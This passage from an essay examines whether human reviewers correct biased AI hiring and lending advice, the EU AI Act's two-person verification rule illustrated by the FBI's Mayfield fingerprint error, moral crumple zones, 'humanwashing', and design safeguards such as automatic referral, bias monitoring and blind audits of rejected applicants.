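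In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Human resources staff picked the person they expected to solve more sums, and bankers picked the person they expected to repay more. About a third received no AI advice, a third received advice from the fair model, and a third received advice from the generic model. The researchers told participants which model they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

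Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model's output strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated the two models as equally fair.

| Advice | Average result of participants' choices | Result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, generic model | 109.8 units repaid | 119.8 |
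| Bankers, fair model | 107.2 units repaid | 114.9 |
| Human resources, generic model | 59.9 sums solved | 64.8 |
| Human resources, fair model | 59.9 sums solved | 61.2 |

When bankers and human resources staff chose without advice, the applicants the bankers picked repaid 109.1 units and those the staff picked solved 59.1 sums, no better than random selection. The models' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

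The advice did change whom participants chose. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, participants chose Italians less often and men more often, and male participants came to favour men. The fair model ignored nationality, but it did not change German participants' preference for German applicants.

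This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer will neutralise a discriminatory model. These reviewers had relevant jobs, knew about the model's bias and had a financial reason to choose well. It is weaker evidence about how often real recruiters would follow such a model, since they don't normally hire people to add up numbers. The low rate of agreement also made any difference between the two models harder to detect. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, by contrast, people's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. That bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for unconscious prejudice.

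Withholding gender from the fair model resembles removing a hazard from a machine, and it worked for gender. But it reduced the hiring model's accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%, and the people who made the final choice could still apply their own preferences, whereas a narrow gap in a press protects people whatever they prefer. Other information, such as income, can also reveal something about a person's gender even if the model is never given their gender.

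In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's summary, concludes that oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for reviewers who receive little more than a warning about a biased model, but it did not test reviewers who had guidance and feedback.

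### Two people to confirm a match

Remote biometric identification systems can, for example, recognise a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the deployer may not act on a match from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The benefit of having a second person check a match depends on how independent the two people's judgments are. Suppose each would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm one false match in a hundred. If the second person knows the first one's verdict and goes along with 60% of the first one's mistakes, both will confirm six in a hundred. The two switches on a robot cell's gate have to be independent for the same reason.

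The Act does little to secure this independence. Recital 73 allows both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. It adds that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. "Separately" arguably means that each person should decide before seeing the other's verdict, since the second check otherwise adds little, but neither the article nor the recital states this.

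A fingerprint case from 2004 shows how several reviewers can share a mistake. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, the FBI searched its database for the source of a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006) describes what followed in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*. The software produced 20 candidates, and an examiner decided that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed, but all three were wrong. The FBI arrested Mayfield and released him about two weeks later, after the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man.

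According to the Inspector General's office, an international panel concluded that knowing the first examiner's verdict had "tainted" the later checks. The panel recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's verdict. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Analysts Faulted in Arrest of Portland Lawyer* reports that the panel also found that the two colleagues had been afraid to contradict a senior examiner. The Inspector General did not find compelling evidence that the verification procedure itself had introduced bias. The FBI later adopted blind verification for certain cases, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

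Other evidence on fingerprints supports blind checks. Simon Cole found that more than one examiner had vouched for 12 of 22 known misidentifications, according to Halkides (2023), in *Circular Reasoning and Task-Irrelevant Information In The Mayfield Case*. This does not show how often a second check fails, because errors that a second examiner caught in time would probably not be on the list. In an experiment by Ulery and colleagues, independent re-examination detected every false match, according to the abstract in *The Accuracy of Fingerprint Identification in Criminal Cases*. Only five examiners had made such a mistake, so the result rests on few cases.

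A blind check keeps the second person from deferring to the first, but the same resemblance can still mislead both. Software that searches millions of records returns the people who look most like the suspect, so any false match will tend to be hard to recognize. The Inspector General's office listed the unusual similarity of the two fingerprints first among the causes of the Mayfield error. Investigators should look for other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, before they act on a match that two people have confirmed.

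The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A second check at a busy border would cause delays, but a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake does the most damage.

### What a person adds besides accuracy

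If people are often poor at catching errors, the case for human oversight must rest partly on other grounds. Corrêa and colleagues call human involvement a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could do all the overseeing. They give two reasons for that choice besides correcting bias.

One argument for human oversight is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of liability does not deter it. Human oversight makes it easier to assign responsibility to someone who can answer for the outcome. This is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't require a person to review each decision. An employer that uses a hiring tool can already pay compensation, and a court can hold it liable whether or not a recruiter signed the rejection.

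A person can also bring empathy to a decision. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks and learns that the student is caring for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline, whereas a system given only the marks would penalise the student. Such a conversation may improve the decision, and many people would value it even if it didn't.

But empathy takes time and contact with the person concerned. A recruiter with 36 seconds for each application has no time to learn about an applicant's family. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for failing to guarantee overseers enough time. Discretion also allows favouritism, as when the German professionals preferred German applicants. Verfassungsblog warns against assuming that people make better decisions because their flaws are more familiar than a machine's.

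These arguments are strongest when the reviewer can hear an objection and change the decision, and much weaker when the reviewer never meets the applicant and has no time to consider the case.

### Taking the blame for a system

A reviewer who adds little accuracy or empathy can still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technological system.

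Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. But the control room did not directly display a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

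Elish argues that blaming the operators for their mistakes hides the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. The Tempe crash, which Elish also discusses, fits the concept less neatly because an attentive operator could have prevented it. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, but they are a reason to ask whether a human reviewer proposed for the sake of accountability could realistically prevent the harm.

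For many reviewers of automated decisions, the lessons from machines do not apply. Corrêa and colleagues favour human involvement, but they call the appointed overseer the last and weakest link in the chain and fear that the AI Act puts a disproportionate burden on that person. They want the employer to define and test the overseer's tasks before assigning them.

A nominal reviewer can also make a bad system look acceptable, as Green argued about government algorithms. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its environmental credentials. They especially object to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors register the result. A person can join that loop and see the effect of each instruction. A hiring decision usually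 lacks this feedback because the rejected applicant goes elsewhere and the recruiter never learns whether the rejection was a mistake.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, the arrangement is probably humanwashing. This is a useful first test, but a recruiter who overrides the tool at random would pass it, and a careful reviewer of a very accurate tool might fail it because they change almost nothing. A better test is whether the reviewer changes wrong decisions more often than right ones.

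### Safeguards for decision systems

Although a decision system can't simply stop, designers can still limit what it does without a person:

| Built-in measure | In practice | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to decide outside tested conditions | The hiring tool gives no score to a CV in a language its provider never tested | Reading that CV in time |
| Automatic referral | The tool sends every application with a career break to a recruiter and hides the score | Judging those applicants |
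| Permission to grant but not refuse | A benefits system can approve a claim, but only an official can reject or suspend one | Making and explaining the refusals |
| Bias monitoring | Software compares how often different groups succeed and raises an alert | Deciding whether a gap is unfair, and what to change |

Refusal and referral are useful only if someone deals with the cases. If the system refers 30 claims a day and staff can handle 20, 200 people will be waiting after 20 working days. An agency should decide in advance what happens when a claim has waited too long, for instance by making a provisional payment. Referral can also discriminate. If most CVs of a kind the system wasn't tested on come from immigrants, immigrants will wait longest for an answer. The system must also detect when a case is outside its tested conditions, which is easy for a CV in Polish but hard for an unusual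 career.

A system that may grant applications but not refuse them follows the same logic as a camera that may order extra stops for a robot arm but not cancel any. This suits benefits, where paying one family doesn't prevent the agency from paying another, but not a job with one vacancy, where offering the job to one applicant denies it to the rest. It can also fail if officials assume that any claim the system did not approve is suspect. Showing them the file without the system's assessment would reduce that risk.

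Monitoring for bias requires data on many decisions. Suppose an employer invites 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. That gap could easily arise by chance. With the same percentages of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. A small employer may therefore have to rely on the provider to combine results from many customers. Monitoring should cover final decisions as well as the tool's output, because the Joint Research Centre experiment found that people add biases of their own. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias, letting overseers explain them, and showing overseers data on their own decisions.

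An employer can also create the return path that Wilson and colleagues find missing. It could interview a small random sample of the applicants the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. If 60 of 300 such applicants over a year turn out to be suitable, about a fifth of the tool's rejections are probably wrong. This requires extra interviews, but it finds mistakes that nobody thought to look for, which planted errors cannot do.

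Even with these measures, people must decide which definition of fairness to use, whether a use is acceptable at all, and whether a claimant's explanation deserves an exception. An agency can make room for that work by using its staff's time differently. Reviewing 10,000 automated decisions for two minutes each takes about 333 hours. If 3% of the people affected object, giving each of them an hour with an official would take 300 hours. That official should have the power to change the decision and should not be the person who approved it. Many people with a good case will never object, so the agency still has to find them through referral, monitoring and random checks.
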